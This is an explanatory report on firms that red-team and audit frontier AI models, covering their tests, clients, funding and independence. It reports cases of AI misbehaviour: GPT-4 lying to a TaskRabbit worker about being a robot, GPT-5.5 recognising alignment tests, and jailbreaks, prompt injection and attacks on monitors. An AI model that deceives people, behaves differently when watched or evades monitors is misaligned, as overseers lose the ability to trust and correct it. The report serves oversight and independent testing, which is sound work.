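# Commercial AI red-teaming and safety-assurance firms: what they do for frontier labs and how independent they are

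## What do outside safety testers do, and how did labs come to use them?

In outside safety testing, companies that build advanced AI let other organisations examine their models for dangerous abilities, weak protections and unwanted behaviour. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT, and labs are the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The outside testers are government institutes, nonprofits and vendors (businesses that sell testing for profit).

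Labs test their own systems extensively, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to use outside testers as well. A lab's staff may fail to anticipate the risks of a system they built themselves, and the lab's desire to release it puts the safety team under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But OpenAI, whose models are tested by outsiders, accepts at least the first reason. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation" among the benefits.

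### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, in hacking or biology for example. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes several ways to run one in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The cheapest is a set of questions that software marks automatically. In a harder test, the model is given control of a computer and passes if it breaks into a target system and finds a hidden "flag". The slowest is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help with how well they do it using existing tools such as internet search.

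A low score on such a test can mean the model is weak, or that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget the institute tried. Such a result shows the minimum the model can do, and a reader who treats it as the maximum will underestimate the risk.

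Other tests, called alignment evaluations, check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They are hard to interpret because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it. Apollo Research, a tester that described its focus in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) as models that "appear aligned but are not", ran one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It put the model in a situation where high scores might lead the lab to block its release or train knowledge out of it, and checked whether the model failed on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that when Apollo read the model's written reasoning, it found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model had recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples. The result is therefore reassuring about how GPT-5.5 behaves when it can often tell it is being tested, but is weaker evidence of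 how it behaves when it can't.

Safeguards are measures that limit a model's misuse or misbehaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and monitoring what users do. Safeguard testers check whether these measures hold against someone determined to get past them. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

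Those experts were red-teaming, which means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find the weaknesses before others do. Red-teaming can be used in almost any of the tests above, which is probably why labs have used the term so loosely. In 2023 OpenAI applied it to nearly all the work that outside experts did on GPT-4. By 2025 the company was separating red-teaming, which stresses particular safeguards, from "expert probing", in which specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and report back through surveys. When a lab says that "external red-teamers" examined a model, it can therefore mean different kinds of work.

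Safety assurance means checking whether evidence supports a lab's claims about safety, and an audit is its most formal kind. A familiar example is an accountant comparing a company's published accounts with its invoices and bank statements. In Brundage and colleagues' definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to determine whether what the lab says is accurate and whether it meets the relevant standards. The audit covers the lab's security practices and decision-making as well as its model, and requires access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. At the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out that the lab had deceived it about anything important.

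The AI Security Institute considers the science of safety testing still too new for anyone to declare a system safe based on independent tests.

### Where outsiders enter a model's life

A lab usually trains a model in two steps. It first trains the model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, and then trains it further on human feedback so that it gives answers people want. During training, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff may use the finished or nearly finished model inside the company for weeks or months before the lab releases it to customers. The lab continues to update the model after release.

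Labs have mostly brought in outside testers just before release. The lab gives them a late checkpoint, they test it, the lab fixes what it chooses to fix, and sometimes they test again. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 external red-teamers who worked on successive snapshots of the model between early March and late June 2024, at different stages of training and safety work. Early access gives the lab time to act on what testers find, but a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for the version that customers get.

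The results then appear, usually in summary, in the system card, a document that the lab publishes with the model to report its safety tests. The card is often the only public record of an outside test, though some testers also publish full reports on their own websites. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the cards can give little detail about how the results were obtained.

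Testing a model just before release misses problems that arise earlier. METR, a nonprofit tester, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public ever gets them. Brundage and colleagues add that a lab might keep a dangerous system for internal use only, and tests of its public products would then reveal little about that system. Outsiders have begun to work on this stage too. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) working inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced the first arrangement to embed outside evaluators in a lab.

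Anyone with an account can test a model after release, and the AI Security Institute does so to see how it performs in real use. The institute would also like to test again whenever a lab adds a significant feature, such as web search or further training by customers, because these can bring out abilities that the first tests did not.

An ordinary account doesn't give testers access to a model without its protections. If a biologist asks a public model how to make a virus more dangerous and it refuses, she doesn't learn whether it could have given a useful answer. That capability matters if someone later finds a way around the refusal, or steals the model and trains the refusals out of it. Labs can therefore supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, and can switch off the filters around it. The institute wants both the helpful-only version and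 the one the public will get, along with the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further itself. OpenAI (2026) points out that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability and do not show how the public product ordinarily behaves.

### Whom the tester answers to

Lab employees who test their own lab's models answer to the lab. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats this internal testing as the core of risk assessment. It says outside testers complement that work by checking the lab's methods and conclusions or by applying independent methods, and that labs may bring them in "at the times and depths" most likely to be informative.

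A contractor is a separate organisation, but the lab is its client. OpenAI's published sample contract terms call the tester a "Supplier" who performs "Services", and class the supplier's work product as confidential information. Such a tester may be scrupulous and very good, but it owes its report to the lab, just as a surveyor hired by a seller owes the report to the seller.

The UK institute answers to the British government rather than to the labs, and it chooses for itself which risks to examine. A nonprofit that takes no fee from labs answers to its board and donors. But neither can test an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. It therefore helps to split independence into parts: who pays, who chooses what to test, who grants access, and who decides what is published.

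OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct financial influence, but the hope of another contract may still influence a tester.

Control of the questions can matter as much, because a tester may honestly answer a question that was too narrow to find the trouble. A lab may still have a practical reason to set the questions itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it ran its own experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. It asked outsiders to review those experiments rather than repeat them, saying that few organisations outside the big labs had the equipment. The reviewers had less freedom than testers who design their own experiments, but their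 comments led to changes in the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

The terms of access set which version of the model a tester receives, with which safeguards, and for how long. By default, OpenAI provides a model intended to be public or production-ready, and it gives deeper access where an evaluation needs it. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its assessors publish about their tests, which it says is to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy. Other labs negotiate their own terms. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees these contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the tests.

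A tester can be strong on one of these parts and weak on another. An unpaid nonprofit that gets a few days with a model may learn less than a paid vendor that gets a month with the filters turned off, but the vendor may be unable to publish what it learned.

### From GPT-4 to the Seoul summit

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, about seven months before the release in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 experts took part, from fields that included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. One expert gave the model tools for searching chemical literature and catalogues, and it used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same steps could be used to find substitutes for a dangerous compound. OpenAI reduced many of the risks the experts identified. It had chosen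 the experts itself, and it acknowledged that they tended to have ties to English-speaking, Western countries and that the selection had probably influenced what they looked for.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, set up copies of itself on rented computers and avoid shutdown, all on its own. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested the model on individual tasks this would involve, such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In an episode that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with one of the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

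ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But OpenAI had not let it train the model further for the task or given it the final version, which handled longer texts and solved problems better, both areas that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own additional training, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement", but it released GPT-4 anyway. In this early case of outside testing, ARC had no evident reason to flatter OpenAI, but its limited access left it with a result that OpenAI itself called preliminary. ARC's evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR, that December.

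In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading labs made voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. For every major public release of such a model, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, drawing on "independent domain experts", to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, self-replication, the control of physical systems, and bias. They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing. The commitments did not specify who would choose the experts, which version of a model the experts would see, or how long they would have to test it.

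Governments then sought to test models themselves. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The following month, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments went further than those of 2023 on timing, with companies agreeing to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy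 a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The text is looser about outsiders. Companies should consider the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate", and they must explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

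## Which firms do this work?

The Seoul commitments let companies choose their own outside testers, and the choices that labs have published come from a small group of organizations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the testers for one major release. Two vendors took part. Irregular tested how well the model could hack, and Gray Swan tested whether hostile text could hijack it while it worked. SecureBio, a nonprofit, assessed biological risks, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for deception, sabotage and disregard of limits.

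In the wider market, many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for ordinary corporate users, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

### Hacking and hijacking

Irregular began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). It runs simulations in which a model tries, for example, to evade antivirus software or break into a network, and it also sells defensive tools. OpenAI named the firm, as Pattern Labs, in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI also summarizes a test by Irregular in its system card for GPT-5.5.

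Irregular tested Astra with three sets of challenges. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges in which the model must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench has ten long attacks, and a third set has 22 shorter exercises in skills such as avoiding detection. Irregular told OpenAI that it ran everything in closed environments without access to the public internet.

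Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability, the top level on its scale, depends on hardened targets. OpenAI still gave Astra that rating. Irregular's results supported it, but the most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own work, in which its experts supervised the model, without guiding it, while it found a way to attack the official release of a widely used browser and another to take control of a hardened operating system.

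Irregular's documented links to other labs appear looser. In an article that accompanied a fundraising announcement, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic used the firm's SOLVE framework to assess the hacking risks of Claude 4, and that researchers at Google DeepMind cited the firm in a paper. Neither link means that the lab hired Irregular to test a model.

Gray Swan specialises in attacks on models and the agents built from them. One kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. The firm holds public contests to break models and reuses the participants' attacks in its tests. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a Gray Swan sales page, puts the number of participants at more than 15,000 and offers private testing by the best of them.

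For Astra, it selected 1,810 attacks from two of its 2026 contests, covering coding, using software tools and controlling a computer. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

Gray Swan also claims to be cited as an external evaluator more often than any other AI red-teaming partner, though the page names no lab. Anthropic's system cards partly support this. Anthropic included a Gray Swan benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in one card, and in a later card it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on the firm's prompt-injection benchmark. These mentions are evidence that Anthropic values the test, but they don't establish that Gray Swan's staff examined the model, because a lab can run a benchmark itself.

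Gray Swan also sells a training method intended to make a model's safety behaviour harder to remove, so it can offer a lab both testing and a possible fix. Haize Labs, a startup that automates attacks on models, is a competitor, but the capability and alignment sections of the Astra card contain no tests by it.

### Deception and sabotage

Apollo Research has the longest visible record with the labs. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 rounds of testing between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 on OpenAI releases, three on Anthropic's and one on Meta's. The research is about scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

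Apollo's tests for scheming have become more direct since 2024. That year, it used 14 tasks to test whether GPT-4o had the abilities scheming would require, such as recognizing that it was an AI and inferring what someone else believed. In 2025, it ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5, which tested whether the model would take covert or deceptive actions as well as whether it could. Later rounds tested for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the lab's control.

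Apollo examined a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment. A contents list from one of Anthropic's system cards shows that the lab has used Apollo, alongside UK AISI and Andon Labs, a startup best known for having models run a simulated vending-machine business. The evidence for the Meta test is Apollo's own list.

It is less clear whether Apollo counts as a vendor. CNBC (2026) groups it with evaluators that "mostly operate as nonprofits", while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls it a company. The website that hosts Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also promotes a product called Watcher, which suggests that Apollo has a commercial side, whatever its legal form. This evidence doesn't justify classing Apollo as simply a charity or a contractor.

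Goodfire, another vendor, studies the patterns of numbers that pass through a model's network as it produces an answer. This could in principle reveal things that the model's words do not. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced in November 2026, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs to help find faults and check alignment. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, but that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This makes the work closer to technical consulting than to an audit.

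### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI relies on several organisations for biology, and most supply test material but do not test the model themselves. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, worked with OpenAI to write 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how at each stage of creating a biological weapon. FutureHouse, a research organisation, produced questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so the model had to answer in its own words. Dyno Therapeutics developed a test of whether a model can predict how well altered virus shells package their contents, which is useful in gene therapy. Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory measurements for drug discovery, provided unpublished data on 411 mutations of a human protein.

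In these cases OpenAI runs the test, marks it and decides what score should cause concern. The marking can change the result. Astra answered 63% of the Gryphon questions correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. OpenAI chose this more cautious reading, but an outside supplier of questions would have had no obvious power to make it do so.

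SecureBio has a larger role. It wrote 322 virology questions that OpenAI runs in-house, and it also tested Astra independently. OpenAI gave it an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio tested the models' biological knowledge, looked at what they refused, and set longer tasks such as rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. On the rebuilding task, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's knowledge scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because SecureBio leaves out questions a model refuses, while OpenAI counts them as successes.

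Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses its biological tests as indicators for both fields. The capability section of the Astra card has no separate outside test of chemical weapons knowledge, and SecureBio's work is not a substitute for one.

### Vendors from the wider industry

Vals AI is a for-profit startup with a background in measuring how useful models are. It builds benchmarks of industry-specific tasks, and its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. Such benchmarks can show whether a model handles a bank's financial documents well, but other methods are needed to test whether it would sabotage the bank.

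Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, made a similar but broader complaint to Curi, that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often models introduce security flaws into software. He works for a competitor in the testing business, but the distinction he draws is real.

Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture. Under Anthropic's embedding arrangement, Faculty employees will test the lab's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture is a very large company in a field of small organisations, and it can probably supply staff faster than a specialist nonprofit can. But Faculty has a smaller public record of frontier safety testing than Apollo or Irregular, so its reputation in this field will depend on its findings.

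### Nonprofit and government testers

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and takes no funding from frontier labs. It is best known for estimating how long a task a model can complete on its own, and OpenAI included this measurement among its outside tests of GPT-5. In 2026, METR also began assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating labs gave it their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

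Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that might work against their users, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that Redwood is an existing collaborator.

UK AISI covers more kinds of risk than any of the vendors. For Astra, it designed a new alignment test that checks whether the model will attack systems outside a simulated hacking exercise when earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. It also reused tests in which the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI lab, to see whether it sabotages safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe these tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and had earlier run them on four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

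Labs often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, so UK AISI also measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors could miss reasoning that Astra does not write down, but UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades them.

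The American counterpart to UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular all tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, and the model's system card contains OpenAI's account of these three outside assessments.

### The same few names

The fourth column lists labs that have named the tester in a card, announcement or statement. The last column lists connections to labs for which the evidence comes from the tester or the press.

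| Organisation | Form and size | Main work | Named by | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | For-profit, began in 2023 | Hacking ability | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, per SiliconANGLE |
| Gray Swan | For-profit; claims 15,000+ contest participants | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Claims use by unnamed frontier labs |
| Haize Labs | For-profit | Automated attacks on models | Not established | Not established |
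| Vals AI | For-profit, about 30 staff | Industry benchmarks | Not established | Not established |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Safeguards, model behaviour | Anthropic, quoted by CNBC | None |
| Goodfire | For-profit | Model internals | OpenAI, quoted by ITPro | None |
| Apollo Research | Legal form unclear | Deception, sabotage | OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta, on Apollo Research's own list |
| Gryphon Scientific, FutureHouse, Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio | Consultancy, research organisation and biotech firms | Material for biology tests | OpenAI | None |
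| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology | OpenAI | None |
| METR | Nonprofit, under 50 staff | Autonomy, company-wide risk | OpenAI; Anthropic, per CNBC | None |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Gaps in alignment tests | OpenAI, quoted by ITPro | None |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Control of untrusted models | OpenAI, quoted by CNBC | None |
| UK AISI | Government | Alignment, hacking, oversight | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
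| CAISI | Government | Hacking | OpenAI | None |

The overlap in assessors is clearest over time. In its 2025 survey answer, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes. Three of those five reappear in the following year's Astra card. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026 for its first embedded work. Two of them, METR and Apollo, were also on the 2025 list. Anthropic has also used Apollo, UK AISI, METR and Gray Swan's benchmarks. It differs from OpenAI mainly in using Faculty and Andon Labs.

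A testing firm that several labs share can run the same attacks on each lab's models and tell a lab how its product compares with a rival's. Gray Swan advertises this service. But a flaw in a shared method can mislead several labs at once. For example, if a new model learns to recognise the style of Apollo's scenarios, Anthropic gets no independent check by hiring the same firm as OpenAI.

The specialists can't easily replace one another. Irregular could not do SecureBio's virology work, and Goodfire's analysis of a network's internals would not replace Gray Swan's crowd of attackers. For any single risk, a lab may realistically have to choose among one or two vendors, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, and a government institute. These counts rely heavily on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google, Meta and xAI may use vendors missing from the table.

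## How do these firms make money?

Only a handful of labs need someone to test their unreleased models, so vendors also sell to ordinary businesses and raise money from investors. Nonprofit testers rely mainly on donations, and labs give some testers free use of their models.

### Fees from labs

In the simplest arrangement, a lab pays a firm a one-time fee to test a model for a particular danger and report the results. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired Irregular to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent it. This report is better evidence of paid work than the citations in system cards and papers. Irregular evidently sells advice as well as tests, and SiliconANGLE reports that it also advises on security plans, compliance and model releases.

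In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks its clients to pay fair market value. It turns down work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it refuses any other grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Employees with a financial interest in a lab do not take part in evaluations of that lab. Apollo wants testing to develop like older, established industries, and it sees fair pay for evaluators as part of that.

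Fair market value is hard to establish, though, when the buyers are so few and don't publish what they pay. The word "generally" also allows exceptions, so the policy doesn't prove that a lab paid for each of the 16 rounds of testing on Apollo's list.

Under a standing contract, the customer pays for a period of time. According to *Vals AI*, a profile by the investment research site Sacra, each Vals AI customer negotiates a subscription to the testing platform and then pays according to how many evaluations it runs. Customers can use private sets of tests, connect them to their own software development, and have people review the results. Under a different kind of continuing arrangement, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty's embedded staff.

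Regular income from a lab lets a firm hire people before the next model arrives, but it also means the firm has more to lose if the lab stops hiring it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### Test suites and attack data

Vals publishes benchmark results for free to build trust and attract customers, according to Sacra. It keeps the questions secret, and *Investing in Vals*, published by a16z, the venture capital firm that led Vals's latest funding round, says it also limits the number of runs on its private tests. If the questions leaked into a model's training data, the model could score well by remembering the answers, and the result would be of little use.

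Labs want these results partly for publicity. In Vals's funding announcement, *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) wrote that labs lack "a credible way to demonstrate continued model progress". He said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited Vals's results in the cards they publish with their models. Labs might pay for that publicity, though the citations don't establish that any did. Most of Vals's benchmarks measure the work of professionals such as lawyers and bankers, so a high score helps a lab sell its model. In August 2026, Vals also announced a hacking benchmark. A high score on that kind of test can oblige a lab to restrict its model.

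Anthropic and the UK government both use Irregular's scoring framework, SOLVE. SiliconANGLE does not report whether either pays for it.

Gray Swan sells both tests and the attacks from its contests. It offers labs a "continuous stream of adversarial findings" to help them design filters and train their models. For example, a lab can train a model on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with the response it should have given, so that it learns to resist them. A lab can also commission a contest on the risks that concern it most. Private testing comes with transcripts, an assessment of each failure's severity, and the raw data from the attempts.

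Selling both attacks and tests to the same lab can make the test results misleading. If the lab trains its model on attacks that later appear in the test, the model may pass because it has seen them before, while remaining weak against new ones. The vendor can prevent this by reserving some attacks for the test, but an outsider would need to know which attacks the lab had bought to check this.

A firm that builds realistic simulations for testing models already has most of what it would need to sell training environments too. An environment is a simulated task with automatic marking, such as a fake company network for the model to break into. A lab can use the same environment to test a finished model or to train a model by letting it learn from thousands of attempts.

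In Krishnan's own account of the business, measuring a model is hard to separate from improving it. He describes AI progress as "hill-climbing", in which developers set a measurable goal, find where the model falls short and improve it. Vals supplies the goals, and one of its products, Vals Smith, lets anyone turn a collection of code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into a custom coding benchmark, with some free credits to start.

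### Monitoring products

Apollo Research began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that manages a smaller organisation's money. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo is therefore now a vendor, although philanthropic money still supports its governance and some of its research.

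Apollo expected demand for its tests to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm and raised its first investment round, led by the fund 50Y. It also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of both the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first to hold this seat. With one vote in three, he cannot block a decision alone.

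Those sales come from Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents while they work. Apollo Research says Watcher processes trillions of tokens a month for large multinationals and fast-growing companies that build agents. If Watcher succeeds, Apollo will depend less on testing fees, and losing a lab as a client would hurt it less.

Apollo Research also tests the monitors that labs build for themselves. Its *From Research to Product* reports that in September 2026 the company attacked the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a similar pilot with Anthropic, and that it is working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found. What Apollo learns from testing clients' monitors could also contribute, in a small way, to its own product, Watcher.

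### Venture capital and takeovers

Venture capital differs from income because investors buy a share of the company, hoping it will be worth much more later. Irregular's $80 million, announced in September 2025, came from a group led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cloud security company Wiz, also invested.

Vals, which has about 30 staff, announced $40 million in funding in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million, so the investors bought roughly a tenth of the company. Krishnan says that revenue has "grown 8x compared with all of 2025", but he doesn't give the starting figure. A rise from $500,000 to $4 million would fit, as would one from $5 million to $40 million. It is also unclear whether the 2026 figure is the money received so far that year or an annual rate projected from recent months.

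Investors who paid these prices need the firms to grow a great deal, and half a dozen labs probably can't buy enough safety tests to make that happen. This probably explains much of the firms' interest in selling to banks, law firms and software companies. Those sales may also make the firms more independent, since a vendor with hundreds of corporate customers can afford to lose a lab. The risk is that safety testing becomes a small sideline whose prestige helps the firms sell other products.

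Investors usually get their money back when a company goes public or someone buys it. Security companies have been the main buyers of firms that test AI systems. In 2024, Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI, and Check Point announced one to buy Lakera. All three firms sold tools for protecting corporate AI systems as well as testing, so they fitted easily into businesses that already protected corporate networks.

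In 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools that developers use to test their own AI applications. When a lab buys such a firm, it gains staff and software, but the firm can no longer test that lab as an outsider. Rival labs would also have good reason not to give the firm access to their unreleased models.

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be worth more on its own. The price would have been more than 12 times Vals's valuation, and it probably reflected Goodfire's researchers and methods more than any income from testing. Goodfire remains separate, but some of its researchers now work with OpenAI.

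### Donations

The nonprofit METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation from labs for its evaluations. According to CNBC, METR also took no money from OpenAI for its August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR's *Why donate?* states that METR also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. During an earlier fundraising drive, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed these gifts as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, and the current ban removes that conflict.

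METR instead gets its money from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For instance, METR's share of the Audacious money exceeded all the contributions it recorded for the year it announced the grant. Even so, METR clearly has much more money than before. These commitments came close to the $80 million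 that Irregular raised from investors, though METR's donors expect no financial return.

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite this money. In her earlier post, she explained that METR competes directly with labs for the same people, at a time when AI companies' pay was rising very quickly. Donations therefore partly serve to help METR match what the labs can offer.

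Much of the nonprofit money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from it, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, including a well-known set of very hard mathematics problems. Its *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from the foundation in October 2026 alone. Apollo also received a grant from the foundation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. These organisations avoid depending on a lab for money, but several would have funding problems at the same time if the foundation changed its priorities.

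Stan argues that even this money is becoming tied to the labs. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If the labs' shares fell, there would be less money to pay for scrutiny of them. But this projection covers giving to every cause, and AI testing would get a small part of it. A donor who owns shares in a lab also has much less control over a tester than a lab that is the tester's client. METR's ban would keep out gifts from current lab employees, but its short public statement of the rule does not mention former employees who have sold their shares.

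### Governments and free access

Governments provide a smaller share of METR's income. The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes this contract as a small part of its income. It also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders. Krishnan says that Vals has "supported" the US Department of Commerce, but does not say whether the department paid.

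METR does accept model access and free tokens from labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Some labs have continued this access between evaluations. Barnes included it in her list of conflicting incentives, but METR still allows it, unlike donations from lab employees.

Free tokens can be worth a lot because thorough tests use so many, and a tester who can't afford long runs may underestimate the model. Donors can cover some of the cost. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 specifically for computing. Such a grant can pay for heavy use of a released model, but not for access to one the lab hasn't released.

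### What is not public

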